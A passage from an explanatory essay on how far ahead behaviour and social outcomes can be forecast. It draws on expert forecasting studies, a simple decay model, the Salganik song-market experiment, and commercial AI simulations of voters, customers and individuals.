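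Older human forecasts provide better evidence. In the tournament that Sotala cites, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead beat other people looking 100 days ahead, so their skill still helped when forecasting most of a year ahead. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where expertise hadn't helped in the short run.

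A simple model shows why subjects might differ like this. Suppose a quantity keeps 80 per cent of its distance from the average each year, and random shocks account for the rest of its variation. A forecaster who measures its present value perfectly can reach an R² of 0.8² = 0.64 one year ahead, 0.64² two years ahead, and so on. A weaker forecaster who can detect only half of the present variation reaches half the R² each year. The last two columns give the same two forecasters' results for a quantity that keeps 99 per cent of its distance.

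| Years ahead | 80% kept, perfect measurement | 80% kept, weaker | 99% kept, perfect measurement | 99% kept, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The better forecaster's lead almost disappears within ten years for the fast-changing quantity, as Barak and Edelman would expect, but hardly shrinks for the slow-changing one. Their claim is therefore probably right about next decade's share prices, but much less likely to hold for population, infrastructure or which countries have the means to build a bomb. A superintelligence planning far ahead would benefit from choosing plans that depend on slow-changing quantities.

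### Hit songs and other social outcomes

*Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that some social outcomes will remain unpredictable however good AI becomes. Whether two people fall in love may depend on their childhoods and on the weather that morning. When people also influence one another, the number of relevant facts grows beyond what anyone could collect. Sunstein accepts that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict such outcomes.

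The summary describes models in the Fragile Families Challenge as "only slightly better" than chance. That is roughly fair for eviction or job loss. But Salganik and colleagues themselves compared the models with a four-variable model, which predicted grades and hardship clearly better than guessing the average would.

An earlier experiment by Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) supports Sunstein more directly. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The others saw no download counts, and the researchers used their choices to measure each song's quality.

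All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits in different worlds. A song that ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another. An early lead attracted more listeners, whose downloads increased the lead. A song among the five best had only about a 50 per cent chance of finishing in a given world's top five.

More data about the songs couldn't have removed this uncertainty, since the songs were identical in every world. A predictor would have needed to know which visitors would arrive first and what each would choose. But 50 per cent is far better than the 10 per cent chance of a song picked at random, and the worst songs rarely did well. A predictor who waited for the first few hundred downloads could do better still. Sunstein accepts that AI may give accurate probability ranges for outcomes in complex systems, but he also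 claims that some of these ranges will never narrow much. In the song market, the range couldn't have narrowed much before the first visitors arrived.

### Simulated populations for sale

Several companies sell predictions of how whole populations will behave. One of them, Aaru, simulates groups of voters or customers with thousands of AI agents. The consultancy EY, which works with Aaru, has said that these agents reproduced its survey of wealthy investors with a median correlation of about 90 per cent. However, generic answers can also produce a high correlation, and the survey measured only what people said. Elections are a better test because the votes are public. Aaru's simulation came within a few hundred votes of the result in a 2024 New York Democratic primary, according to the news site Semafor, but one success that a company chooses to mention is weak evidence without a list of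 all its forecasts.

Joon Sung Park, who led the study based on interviews with 1,052 Americans, founded Simile with colleagues from Stanford. The company announced $100 million in funding in February 2026. Simile has published more research than most of its competitors, but that research measured how well simulations match people's answers in surveys and experiments. A shop that uses such a simulation to decide what to stock needs to know whether the simulation predicts sales better than last year's figures do.

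Other companies sell predictions about individuals. The New York start-up millionways launched a model called Thorsten-4 in November 2026 and claimed it was 90 per cent accurate. It builds a profile from someone's emails, calls or interviews and simulates how they might respond. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) compares Thorsten-4 with an older method that counts different types of words. That method explained about 5 per cent of the variation in a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people. A newer model may extract much more information from the same text, but 90 per cent accuracy could be no better than always predicting the most common response.

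Customers could check any such claim if the company published all its forecasts before the event and compared them with a simple baseline, such as a poll average.

Prediction markets offer a cruder test, since a forecaster who is no better than the current price will not make money for long. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. He said it could not do so again, because it had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were competing for the rest.
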